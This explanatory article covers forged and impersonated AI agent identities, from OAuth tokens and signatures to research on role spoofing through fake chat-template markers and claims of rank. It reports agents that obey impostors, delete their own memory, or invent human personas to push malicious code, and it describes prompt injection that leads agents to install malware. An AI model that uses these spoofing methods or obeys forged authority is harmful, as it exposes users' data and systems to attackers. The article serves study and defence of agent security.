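# Forged and impersonated AI agent identities

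## AI agents and how computers check identity

An AI agent is software built on a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as calling other programs or sending messages. Companies now let agents read customer records, place orders and hand work to other agents, often based on who an agent claims to be. An attacker who forges, steals or invents that identity can get whatever the real agent could have. The methods for preventing this come mostly from older computer security work, which was designed for people with passwords and programs that did the same thing every night, and agents do not closely resemble either.

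### Agents and how they divide work

A chatbot produces text and stops, while an agent runs in a loop. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that plans a next step, acts with the tools available to it, observes the outcome and starts again. The language model does the planning. Software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and passes the results back as new input.

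A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that exchange messages and divide a task among them. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a traveller who, instead of visiting a train company's website and then a hotel's, has one agent arrange the journey by contacting the train company's agent and the hotel's agent. The traveller's agent is the orchestrator, the agent that splits a task and chooses which other agents do the parts. The traveller is its principal, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. The hotel's agent has a different principal, the hotel, and before it charges a room to the traveller's account, it needs a way to check that the request comes from an agent acting for that traveller.

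Arrangements like this were still unusual inside companies in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, and found that most had several agents but seldom connected them on purpose. Coding assistants were the main exception, since they start extra agents to work on parts of a programming job in parallel. Agents that dealt with customers had narrow duties and strict limits. Private individuals were less cautious, and their general-purpose agents had begun to use company services. A firm that has never built a multi-agent system may therefore already be dealing with agents run by outsiders.

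### The vocabulary of identity checking

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes widely used guidelines on digital identity. The *Glossary* for these guidelines carefully defines most of the terms, though NIST wrote it with human account holders in mind.

An identifier is a name or number that refers to an agent. It has to be unique within some context, so that "claims-agent-7" refers to only one agent at one company, but it proves nothing by itself because anyone can type it. A credential is something a party presents to prove an identity, such as a password, key, token or certificate. NIST defines the term more narrowly in its glossary, where a password is an "authenticator" and a "credential" is the record that ties the authenticator to an account. Hardly anyone writing about agents makes this distinction, and even NIST's blog post on agent identity, *Back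 to the Future*, uses "credentials" for keys and tokens.

Authentication means checking that a party is who it claims to be. In practice, the party shows that it possesses and controls a secret bound to an account. The system infers the party's identity from this, and the inference is reliable only if no one else has the secret. Authorisation means deciding what an authenticated party may do. For example, a payroll agent that has proved its identity should still not be allowed to read medical files.

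Much of AI agents' access depends on digital passes called bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a secret key. An API key, a fixed string of characters that a program sends with its requests to another program, also works for whoever holds it. NIST warns that neither bearer tokens nor API keys prove identity, and that developers often leave both unprotected in configuration files and logs.

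A digital signature gives stronger evidence. The signer has two linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may know. The signer's software uses the private key and the message to compute the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message and the key pair, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. A valid signature shows who issued a message and that nobody altered it. It does not hide the contents, and it does not stop replay, in which someone records a signed message and sends it again. To prevent replay, a service can send the caller a fresh random value to sign. A valid signature on that value shows that the caller controls the private key now.

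A public key is only a long number, however, and the verifier still has to learn whose it is. It can learn this from a certificate, a digital document that binds the key to an identifier. A certificate authority, which is an organisation the verifier already trusts, signs the certificate.

### One legitimate request, step by step

Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company tells an agent to fetch the repair history for one policy. The company's records service relies on OAuth, a standard that lets software reach protected data without using the account holder's own password. A separate program, the authorisation server, issues the tokens that grant access. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, distinguishes two checks that are needed when an agent acts for a user. One establishes that the agent software is the client it claims to be,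 and the other that an authenticated user meant to delegate this permission to it. The records service itself performs neither check.

1. The agent asks for access to policy records. The authorisation server has the handler sign in, checks the password, and displays what the agent has requested. The handler clicks to approve. Nobody checks whether the handler read the screen.

2. The agent sends the approval to the authorisation server with its own client identifier and, if it has one, a credential of its own. The server checks that the approval is genuine and belongs to this client, then issues a bearer token good for reading policy records for one hour. The worth of the client identifier depends on how the agent came by it. Where a server lets any software register itself without a login, as South points out, the identifier leads back to no known developer or company.

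3. The agent opens an encrypted connection to the records service. The service presents a certificate and the agent checks it, so the agent has evidence of which service it has reached. An ordinary connection of this kind authenticates only the service, which has so far received no evidence about its caller.

4. The agent sends its request with the token attached. The service checks that the authorisation server really issued the token, that the hour has not run out, and that the token was meant for this service and not for some other. A token that fails gets an error and no data. The service takes it on trust that the sender is the agent to which the server gave the token, because nothing in a bearer token can show that.

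5. The service compares the request with the token's scope, the list of things it permits. Reading a repair history falls within the scope. Had the agent tried to delete the file, the service would have refused for insufficient scope. But the scope covers policy records in general, so the service also takes it on trust that the handler wanted this policy and not the one next to it.

6. The service returns the repair history and writes a log entry. If the token identifies only the handler, the log will record that the handler read the file. South describes this as common: companies often log an agent's actions in a form that no one can tell apart from the user's own.

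If someone copies that token out of a log file at five past ten, the thief will get the same results as the agent from the checks in steps 4 and 5 until the hour is up. A stronger credential that requires the caller to sign each request with a private key would defeat this attack, but it would not help with a genuine agent that has misread its instructions. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *AI Identity* that authentication establishes who is communicating, but not what that party is about to do.

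### How agents reach tools and each other

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common format through which agents find and use outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. A program called an MCP server offers a list of tools, such as "look up a policy", with a description of each and the inputs it needs, and the agent's software calls the one that the model selects. The main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The original design had no authentication. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that the protocol now relies on OAuth and a related sign-in standard. In the July version, every request also carries an identifier for the client. In the published example,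 this is a name and version number that the client fills in itself, so any proof of identity has to come from the token sent with it. MCP's authorisation rules don't cover how the MCP server then logs in to the records system behind it, which South found developers often handle with custom code.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another, whereas MCP connects an agent to a tool. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026, and Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol. In his example, a planner agent hands a route-finding job to a vendor's agent it has never dealt with. Neither agent sees the other's model, tools, memory or plan. The planner gets an agent card (a file in which an agent advertises its name, skills and address), a task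 number and progress reports. A2A has a place for authentication details but, as Otsuka and colleagues read it, leaves decisions about identity and authorisation to other protocols.

### Why agents strain these systems

Most organisations have two kinds of account, one for people and one for fixed programs, and they tend to give agents the second kind. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that this extends the worst practices for program accounts to agents, with keys that last for years and permissions that nobody reviews. The classification is also inaccurate, because a fixed program such as a backup tool copies the same folders every night, while an agent chooses its actions as it runs, from inputs its developer never saw, and can pass work on to other agents.

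An orchestrator may start a worker agent for a single sub-task and shut it down minutes later, but a key issued for a year will stay valid for almost a year after the agent is gone. Security engineers can issue credentials that expire within minutes, but an investigator may then find a log entry naming an agent that no longer exists. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) stresses that such short-lived agents have lasting effects, and proposes recording each agent's operator, tools and permissions, the period when those permissions applied, and the person or process that authorised the agent. It is also unsettled whether the information that identifies an agent should last for one task or stay fixed, a question Booth and colleagues put to the public in February 2026.

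Agents are also easy to copy. Unlike a fingerprint, a model, software package or key can be duplicated indefinitely, and Otsuka and colleagues note that no cryptographic mark distinguishes the copies. Two copies that hold the same key look like one agent to a service. Network addresses do not solve this problem, since several agents may share a device and one agent may run across many, as *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) observes. It is also unclear what "which agent is this?" refers to. Two rival insurers may use the same model. One may rewrite its agent's standing instructions overnight, which changes what the agent does but not the model, and then run a thousand copies of the result at once. A credential can identify one of these things, such as a running process, without identifying the others.

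An agent that serves several people must also track whose authority applies to each request. OAuth was designed for one user approving one application, but a team may put an agent in a shared chat channel where a manager and a trainee both give it work. If the trainee asks for salary figures that only the manager may see, the agent needs to apply the trainee's permissions, and the manager's permissions when the manager asks. South found no popular protocol that supports agents shared in this way.

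The instructions given to agents are loose. When someone presses a button marked "approve payment", the click clearly records what they agreed to. An agent may instead receive a long forwarded email thread and the words "please sort this out". It has to infer both the task and the limits of its authority from these, and no token records what the request covered. South treats this ambiguity as a main reason that agents need new ways of checking identity and permission.

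According to industry figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% use shared API keys for them. When ten agents share one key, the service cannot tell which of them made a request, even if its other checks are good.

Specialists disagree about how much of this is new. NIST regards much of it as a repeat of old mistakes, such as shared passwords and keys that never expire, and holds that existing standards can already handle many uses of agents. Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity systems for agents need to be designed from first principles. NIST's position is the stronger one within a single company. The insurer's request could go through smoothly because one organisation employed the handler, approved the agent and ran both the authorisation server and the records service. The traveller's agent and the hotel's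 agent have no common owner, and the project that Booth and colleagues propose at NIST initially excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

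## What counts as a forged or impersonated agent identity

Synthetic-identity risk is a recent name for the danger that an attacker will pass off one agent as another. McKinsey's *Deploying agentic AI with safety and security*, an October 2025 playbook for technology executives, defines it as the risk that adversaries "forge or impersonate agent identities to bypass trust mechanisms". In the playbook's example, an attacker forges the digital identity of an insurer's claims-processing agent and requests claim histories. The insurer's system accepts the agent's credentials without detecting the impersonation and releases policyholders' data.

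The example is hypothetical and doesn't explain how the attacker got credentials that the system would accept. The attacker might have made a fake that the system failed to check, copied the real agent's key, or registered a new agent under a plausible name. An insurer trying to prevent a repeat would need to know which, because a better signature check would stop a fake but not a copied key. McKinsey also reports that 80 per cent of organisations have encountered risky behaviour from AI agents, but that figure covers agents that exposed data or entered systems without authorisation, not forged agent identities.

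The term is easy to confuse with synthetic identity fraud, an older financial crime. *Synthetic Identities*, a report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes how criminals combine real data, such as a stolen US Social Security number, with an invented name, date of birth or address. The resulting person looks real on paper but does not exist. They open bank accounts in that name and build a credit history until they can take out a large loan, and there is no real victim to report the fraud.

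The forged claims agent is closer to ordinary identity theft because a real claims agent exists, and its operator could in principle notice requests the agent never made. JumpCloud's *What is Synthetic-Identity Risk?*, an explainer from an identity-management software vendor, also treats the agent version as identity theft for machines.

The financial crime does have a close parallel in how organisations enrol new agents. North Korean operatives have combined stolen or borrowed personal details with fabricated online profiles to get remote jobs, and Recorded Future reports confirmed infiltrations at 64 or more US companies. The employers then gave the operatives legitimate credentials, so every later login check worked as intended even though the hiring had been a mistake. An attacker who registers an invented agent exploits the same weakness in enrolment.

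### Four kinds of false identity

An attacker can forge an agent's identity without its credential, use a stolen credential, or invent an agent that doesn't exist. A genuine agent can also claim a role it doesn't have.

**Forged without the credential.** The attacker gives the verifier, which may be a records service, a website or another agent, a name such as "claims-agent-7", perhaps with the version number and formatting that the real agent uses. The attack fails if the verifier requires a signature made with the real agent's private key, which the attacker lacks. It succeeds if the verifier accepts an identifier as proof. It can also succeed if the verifier doesn't check who signed a certificate, because anyone can generate a key pair and write a certificate that binds the public key to "claims-agent-7", and its signature will be mathematically valid.

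OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats from a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, describes a variant in which a rogue agent gains access by copying a legitimate agent's interaction style and decision-making. Style is even weaker evidence of identity than a name, because language models imitate style well.

**An attacker can impersonate an agent with a stolen credential.** The verifier receives a real token or a valid signature, so authentication succeeds. OWASP describes an attacker who finds a company agent's long-lived API token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it to get into one company service after another until someone revokes or replaces the token. The attacker never has to talk to the agent, so safeguards in the agent's conversations don't stop the attack.

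Google Cloud binds access tokens to a certificate that belongs to one agent, according to its *Agent Identity overview*. In such schemes, the caller must prove that it controls the matching private key, so a stolen token is useless by itself. A thief who also steals the private key can still pass this check, as can malicious software on the agent's machine, which can use the key without copying it.

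At that point the defender has to rely on the credential expiring, someone revoking it, or someone noticing odd behaviour. OWASP recommends using a second model to detect departures from an agent's usual behaviour. This may catch a thief who downloads the whole database at once, but it is less likely to catch one who requests only what the agent normally would. It will also raise false alarms if the agent's work varies from task to task.

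An attacker can also invent a new agent instead of impersonating an existing one. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's summary of one entry in an OWASP list, calls this "synthetic identity injection" and gives the example of attackers who register a fake persona called "Admin Helper" to inherit trust. The authorisation server issues the fake agent a valid credential, so when the agent presents it, the verifier correctly identifies the caller as the agent registered as Admin Helper.

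Stronger keys and shorter expiry times therefore make no difference. Someone should have checked at registration who was asking and whether the organisation had approved any such agent, which could have stopped the attack. Careful authorisation also limits the damage, since an agent should not gain permissions by having "admin" in its name. A server that lets any software register itself without a login, which South identified as a weakness, has no registration check.

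Some attacks combine an invented agent with the misuse of real credentials. OWASP describes a "shadow agent" that an attacker creates inside a company and that inherits legitimate credentials. A service that checks only the credentials will accept this agent, but an administrator who compared the running agents with a list of approved ones would find that it wasn't on the list.

**A genuine agent that claims a false role.** Suppose a purchasing agent signs in with its own key and then writes that it is acting as the finance director's approver. Its credential is valid and proves which agent sent the message, but not that the agent has that role. The attack fails if the verifier checks the sender's role in a record the sender cannot edit, or requires the director's signed approval. It can succeed if the verifier is a language model that accepts the role stated in the message.

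Such claims are harder to check in a chain of agents. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker repeatedly escalates a request between agents that depend on each other until the system grants access on the assumption that an earlier agent validated the request.

### Spoofing and impersonation

Writers on agent security call most of these attacks "spoofing" or "impersonation", but they disagree on the difference. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a review that draws on 180 studies, defines spoofing as faking an entity's identity or credentials to deceive a system, for example with a false name or address. Impersonation, by its definition, means posing as one particular agent or user in order to be trusted or to get that party's access or privileges.

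Most attacks fit both definitions. Someone who sends requests under the claims agent's name is both faking an identifier and pretending to be a specific agent. In one of Raza and colleagues' examples, an adversary steals an API key, so the credential is real. Their distinction is useful mainly for the invented agent. "Admin Helper" counts as spoofing because the name is false, but not as impersonation because it doesn't pretend to be a specific agent.

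JumpCloud defines spoofing as pretending to be someone or something else on a network, and impersonation as acting as a trusted entity to gain access, so the two definitions barely differ. Its account of "forgery" also includes stolen certificates and leaked keys. This obscures a practical difference, since a careful check rejects a forged certificate but accepts a stolen one. Standards for access tokens use "impersonation" differently, for an arrangement that lets one party act as another with permission.

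OWASP puts spoofing and impersonation under one heading, "Identity Spoofing & Impersonation / Agent Identity Compromise". The entry covers attackers who pose as agents, human users or outside services, and it includes the theft of an agent's long-term identity. Among its six scenarios, the stolen cloud token and the copied behaviour are clear cases of a false agent identity. In another, an attacker acts under a human user's identity so that the user takes the blame, which does not require a false agent identity.

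In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a shorter list, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which groups the same risks differently. It puts spoofed messages between agents under insecure communication, while PointGuard AI places the invented persona under identity and privilege abuse. A company that sorted its incidents by the two lists would get different counts of identity attacks. The evidence for the entries is also uneven. OWASP says in its launch announcement that the risks are not theoretical, and it names incidents for memory poisoning and rogue agents, but none for the spoofed messages that it says "misdirected entire clusters".

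### Hard cases

**A genuine agent misled by injected text.** In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in an email, web page or document, and the model follows them when it reads the text. Prompt injection is far better studied than impersonation. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers and found that 66 per cent concerned attacks on a model's inputs, a group that includes prompt injection.

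OWASP counts it as identity spoofing when injected text causes an agent with email privileges to send malicious messages on behalf of a legitimate user. The messages deceive their recipients about what the user wanted. But the agent is the user's and has permission to send email, so a perfect check of both facts would let the messages through. The attacker has misused the agent's authority without faking its identity, which security engineers call a "confused deputy" problem. The attack counts as impersonation if the injected text claims to come from someone in particular, such as the company's administrator. The model then receives a false role, and a check on who wrote the text would stop the attack.

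Taking over an agent's software is a different case. In OWASP's example, an attacker compromises a human-resources agent and uses its permissions to create fraudulent accounts. If the attacker controls the program and sends requests with its key, this amounts to using a stolen credential, because other systems are dealing with the attacker under the agent's name. If the attacker only fed the agent misleading text, the identity is still genuine. The accounts system receives the same requests either way, so an investigator would have to examine the agent to tell which had happened.

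In another of McKinsey's examples, a compromised scheduling agent in a healthcare system asks a clinical-data agent for patient records, falsely claiming that the task comes from a licensed physician. The clinical-data agent releases them. McKinsey classifies this as "cross-agent task escalation", in which malicious agents exploit trust to gain privileges, rather than as synthetic-identity risk.

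One reason to keep the examples apart is that better authentication of agents would expose a forged claims agent but would only confirm the scheduling agent's identity. The scheduling example still counts as a false identity because a genuine agent falsely assumed a role. The clinical-data agent released the records because of a false statement about whose request it was handling. Requiring evidence that a physician had made the request, such as the physician's digital signature, would have exposed the false statement.

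**The model can change while the key stays the same.** If an insurer replaces the model in its claims agent but keeps the key, a hospital that gives the agent access to treatment records still receives valid signatures, although the agent may now make different decisions. Lambda Stratum's *Identity authority and boundaries*, a page from a small protocol project, treats an agent as the same actor when its model, skills or infrastructure change, so that responsibility stays in one place.

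This works well for deciding whom to blame, but less well for a hospital that tested the old model and granted access based on the results. The hospital also could not easily detect the change. Attestation, which is signed evidence of what software is running where, might in principle reveal it, but OWASP wrote in December 2025 that cryptographic attestation mechanisms for language models did not yet exist.

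An insurer that changes the model behind its agent misrepresents the agent only if the change contradicts what the insurer claimed. If its certificate identifies only "the claims agent of this company", the certificate is still accurate after an upgrade. If the insurer promised a hospital a particular model and substituted a cheaper one without telling it, the insurer has made a false claim about the agent, though this is closer to mislabelling a product than to impersonation. An outsider who used the insurer's key with a different model would be using a stolen credential.

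If the insurer runs two copies of its agent with the same key, the service cannot tell them apart, but it still correctly identifies whose agent is calling. Lambda Stratum would not allow even this, because it requires each identity to correspond to only one agent at any time. Many companies could not meet that requirement because they commonly share API keys among agents.

A contractor who keeps a copy of the agent and its key after the contract ends, and goes on using both, is an impostor. The software is identical and the key is still valid, but the contractor no longer has permission to use the identity. Nothing in the copy's requests shows this, so the service will keep accepting them until the insurer revokes the key.

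**A human posing as an agent.** A person can send requests by hand to an interface meant for agents, and authentication cannot establish whether a person or a model wrote them. A person who uses another party's agent token is therefore using a stolen credential, just as a program would be. A person can also invent an agent, as people could on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. This misleads anyone who relies on the account being an agent, such as a researcher studying how agents talk to one another.

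**An agent posing as humans.** In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent invented human personas to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The agent faked human identities, so the episode is closer to synthetic identity fraud than to a forged agent identity.

### A working definition

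Synthetic-identity risk is the risk that an adversary gets past a trust-based check by making a false claim about which agent is acting, who controls it, what role it has, or which principal it acts for. The claim can be explicit, like a typed name, or implicit, like the use of someone else's key. A definition based on fake credentials would miss the stolen token, the registered "Admin Helper" and the scheduling agent, which all involve valid credentials.

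This definition is broader than McKinsey's use of the term because it includes the scheduling agent. It is narrower than the entry in OWASP's catalogue because it excludes a genuine agent that follows injected text when that text makes no false claim about its source. It also excludes agents that pose as people, and agents that cause harm under their own names by misreading an instruction or pursuing a goal nobody gave them. An anonymous agent that makes no claim about itself is not an impostor either, although a website may have good reasons to block it.

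## Identity and role claimed in messages

A records service can detect a forged token by checking its signature mathematically. A language model has no equivalent check for the claim "the finance director has approved this". It has to infer from the text who wrote each part, and models often get this wrong.

### One stream of text

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in a single sequence. Before each step, the harness assembles that sequence from the company's standing instructions, the user's requests, the model's earlier replies and whatever the tools have returned. A set of formatting rules called a chat template marks where each message starts and ends and adds a word for its author's role, usually system, user, assistant or tool. None of these roles means "another agent", so a developer has to present another agent's message as if it came from a user or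 a tool.

The role markers are special tokens that only the chat template can insert. If an attacker types the same characters into an email, the software splits them into ordinary tokens. The forged marker looks the same as the real one on a screen, but the model receives different tokens for each, so it always has the information it needs to tell them apart.

Roles matter because developers train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything a tool returns. If a web page contains an instruction to forward the user's email, the model should treat it as part of the page, not as an order. Role spoofing makes a model treat text as coming from someone with more authority than its real author. A model that ranks sources perfectly can still be deceived, because it gives a forged user message the priority of a real one.

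### Fake content and fake structure

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways an attacker can imitate a user's message. Fake content imitates the way a user writes. A short, plainly worded request in the middle of a tool result is an example, since tools mostly return data and users mostly make requests. Fake structure imitates the template's markers, so that the tool result seems to end early and a new message from the user seems to begin. The attacks they tested on agents used both.

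They ran the attacks in two environments. The first was AgentDojo, an existing test environment for prompt injection. They used its office tasks and tested each model on over a hundred random pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. Because models refuse some of the attacker's tasks no matter who asks, the researchers also had the real user request the same tasks and compared how often the models carried them out in each case. They built the second environment themselves, with 24 tasks in five settings such as bank accounts and calendars. Any task could serve as the user's request or the attacker's, so a model had little reason to refuse one and not the other.

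| Model | AgentDojo: user asks | AgentDojo: attacker injects | Injected rate as share of user rate | Simple environment: attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% | not reported |
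| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | not reported | not reported | not reported | 98.5% |

Several models had attack success rates above 95 per cent, but this figure measures different things in the two environments. In the simple environment, it is the share of attacks that succeeded. In AgentDojo, it is the attack's success rate divided by the model's success rate when the real user asks for the same tasks. Claude Opus 5 carried out fewer than a third of the injected tasks in AgentDojo, but it also carried out fewer than a third when the real user asked. Its ratio of 103.6 per cent is within the margin of error of 100, so it does not show that the model follows forged requests more often than real ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted more than a quarter of the attacks in the simple environment and almost none in AgentDojo, so a model should not be judged on one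 test.

These tests favoured the attacker in one respect, because the tools passed on the attacker's text unchanged. Many real tools "escape" characters such as line breaks and quotation marks, rewriting them so that they can't pass for formatting. AgentDojo does this by default. When the researchers switched that default back on, the attack still reached 86.6 per cent of the user's rate against GPT-5.4, but it failed against Claude Opus 5. When they kept the escaping but changed the format of the tool results to JSON, another common format, the attack worked on both models, at 82.6 and 83.6 per cent of the user's rate. Escaping is easy and worth doing, but its effect seems to depend on details that few developers would think to test.

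### A rule that ordinary training never tests

To assign a role correctly, a model only has to find the last real marker and read the role word that follows it. Edelman and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can do this without error on any conversation up to a fixed length. Commercial models are far larger, so a lack of capacity can't explain the failure.

Their proof also suggests why training may not teach a network to ignore fake markers. The network they construct has a setting, η, that fixes how much a fake marker counts compared with a real one. At η = 0, the network ignores fake markers and always finds the true role. At η = 1, it accepts whatever role follows the most recent marker, real or fake, so an attacker can choose the role. In a conversation with no fake markers, every value of η produces the same output, so training on such conversations does not push η toward 0.

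The same network can also use content as a shortcut for inferring role. It can score each word x as log(D_u(x)/D_t(x)), where D_u(x) is the word's frequency in users' messages and D_t(x) is its frequency in tool results, and then average the scores over nearby words. The score is positive for words typical of users and negative for words typical of tools. This usually gives the right role unless text from one source is written to resemble text from another. Edelman and colleagues conclude that role spoofing is a failure to generalise, because the model learns a mixture of several rules that fit the training data almost perfectly, and the wrong ones fail on text unlike anything in training.

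Researchers asked models whether a given snippet had come from a tool, to see which cues the models use. In one version of the test, they pasted several genuine messages into a single message, which made the content misleading without any false markers. In the other, they filled the messages with random web text, so the content gave no clue to its source, and added fake markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash was almost never wrong in the first version but failed in the second. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes on misleading content than on fake markers. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they show that models differ but are a poor basis for ranking them.

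The researchers tested whether training models on examples of the attack would protect them, starting with very small models trained in stages that roughly copy the training of a commercial one. After learning from clean conversations, the small models resisted fake structure but fell for fake content. After further training on misleading content, they resisted fake content but fell for fake structure, because they trusted markers whether real or fake. An attack that combined fake structure with fake content worked both before and after the further training.

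They then repeated the test on Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Before any extra training, it identified the author correctly in every clean conversation and in none of the attacked ones. One copy, trained against fake content, scored 100 per cent on kinds of fake content it had not seen. It scored 36.2 per cent on fake markers in unfamiliar styles and zero on imitations of Qwen's own markers. A second copy, trained against fake markers, scored 100 per cent on fake markers in every style tested and zero on fake content.

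This is good evidence that a defence against one kind of cue doesn't carry over to the other. It is weaker evidence against training as a defence in general, because neither copy was trained on both kinds of example. Edelman and colleagues accept that future models trained on such attacks may be immune to the ones in their study. But they worry that a model may again learn a shortcut that fits the new examples, and fail on the next variation.

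### Claims of rank

An attacker who can already write to an agent as its user may not need to forge a role, because claiming a job title may be enough. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a set of security tests for multi-agent systems, includes impersonation as one of six attacks. It has one four-agent system and ten impersonation cases for each of five fields: education, law, finance, healthcare and news. In each case, a harmful request comes with a statement that somebody important has made or approved it. The attack counts as successful if an agent uses the tool that does the harm.

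In one case, the sender claims to be a doctor on the compliance board and tells the agents to remove references to an allergic reaction from a patient's diagnostic report. The agents report that they have done so. In another, a self-described senior editor authorises the agents to publish political stories without fact-checking.

The researchers ran ten models in three arrangements provided by AutoGen, a software kit for building multi-agent systems. Impersonation succeeded on average in 78 per cent of cases when an orchestrator assigned the work, 80 per cent when the agents took turns in a fixed order, and 82 per cent when each agent chose the next. Individual results ranged from 40 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to 98 per cent for GPT-4o mini, both in the fixed order. Each of these figures is based on 50 cases, so small differences mean little.

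Kavathekar and colleagues attribute the success largely to agents' deference to apparent authority. They can't establish this, because they report no run in which the same harmful requests arrived without the claim of rank. The agents might have altered the diagnostic report for anyone who asked, in which case the doctor's title made no difference. Other results from the same tests make this plausible. For example, one agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious and then deleted them anyway.

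The results also depended heavily on the surrounding software. Impersonation succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, in 94 per cent of cases in AutoGen's fixed order and 6 per cent under an orchestrator in CrewAI, another agent framework. In the news case, which ran on CrewAI, the agent's written reasoning mentions "expected criteria" under which unverified news gets distributed. This suggests that the task description may have asked for the harmful result, in which case the agent was not simply obeying an editor. The TAMAS rates are best read as the share of harmful requests with a false title that these systems carried out, since how much the title added is unknown. All the models tested have since been replaced by their makers.

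### The same name in a new channel

An agent may fail to use reliable evidence it has about who is writing to it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers talked to a group of agents and tried to make them misbehave. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine, had an email account and lasting memory, and could run commands. The agents talked with people on Discord, a chat service where users can change their display name but not their account number.

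An agent called Ash ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and had an owner named Chris. A researcher who wasn't the owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected that the account number hadn't changed and refused again.

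The researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash under the same false name. The model's input there didn't include the earlier conversation or its earlier suspicions. Ash accepted the display name and confident tone as sufficient proof of identity. On the impostor's orders, it began to prepare a shutdown and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of dealings with people. The impostor also got Ash to change its name and hand over administrative access.

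Another episode had shown how much influence the real Chris had over Ash. A different researcher spent over an hour pressing Ash to leave the server, and Ash agreed to go. Chris then told Ash in one message that the server was Ash's own, and Ash stayed.

This single incident with one agent doesn't show how often the trick would work, and the study also records manipulation attempts that the agents recognized. But it helps explain how the trick works, because the same agent made both a right and a wrong decision about the same person. Ash compared account numbers when the conversation contained something to compare with. In the new channel, it had no instructions identifying the owner's account number.

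Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent number into the agent's standing instructions, which would carry over from one channel to the next. They add that this helps only on Discord. An owner who also writes by email and through other services would need an equally stable identifier on each, and some services may not offer one. The safeguard is also weak because the model would still make the comparison, and Ash could edit its own instruction files. An impostor would find it harder to get past ordinary code that compared the sender's number with the owner's before the message reached the model.

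### Orders from a genuine colleague

Even when an agent knows for certain which other agent sent a message, the sender may be passing on an attacker's instruction. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *The Dark Side of LLMs*. They tried to get 18 models to install malware that gives an attacker control of the computer, and they delivered the instruction in three ways.

In the first test, the person talking to the agent included the instruction in a request, and 17 of the 18 models carried it out at least once. In the second, an innocent user asked the agent a question, and the agent looked up the answer in a document where the attacker had hidden the instruction as tiny white text on a white background. This worked on 15 models. The third test used two agents. One answered the user's questions and read the poisoned document, but couldn't run commands. It asked a second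 agent that could, and the second agent ran the malicious software. This worked on all 18 models, and the user still received a correct answer.

Later papers quote two figures for the third test, 82.4 per cent and 100 per cent. Both are the share of models found vulnerable, not the chance that a given attack will succeed. The 82.4 per cent comes from an earlier version of the paper, in which 14 of 17 models were vulnerable. The 100 per cent comes from the current version, which covers 18 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the current version, the researchers tried six variants of the malicious instruction up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if the software ran even once.

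Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people or documents. The evidence for this difference comes from only three models, because the other 15 ran the software whether the instruction came from a user, a document or another agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused the instruction when it came from a document, and Llama 4 refused it from both the document and the user. All three ran the software when another agent asked.

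But the third test changed more than the sender. In the first two tests, the command came with sentences meant to persuade the model, which may have aroused suspicion. In the third, the second agent received the bare command, and its only job was to execute what the first agent sent and return the output. A fairer test would have had a person send the same bare command to the same agent. Without that comparison, the three changes from refusal to compliance might reflect trust in another agent, a less suspicious message or a narrower job. The researchers also deliberately gave the agents only brief standing instructions, so the results describe models with little added protection.

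No identity in this experiment was false. The first agent was the second agent's colleague and did send the message. A digital signature on the message would have been valid and would have given the second agent another reason to comply.

### Interception between agents

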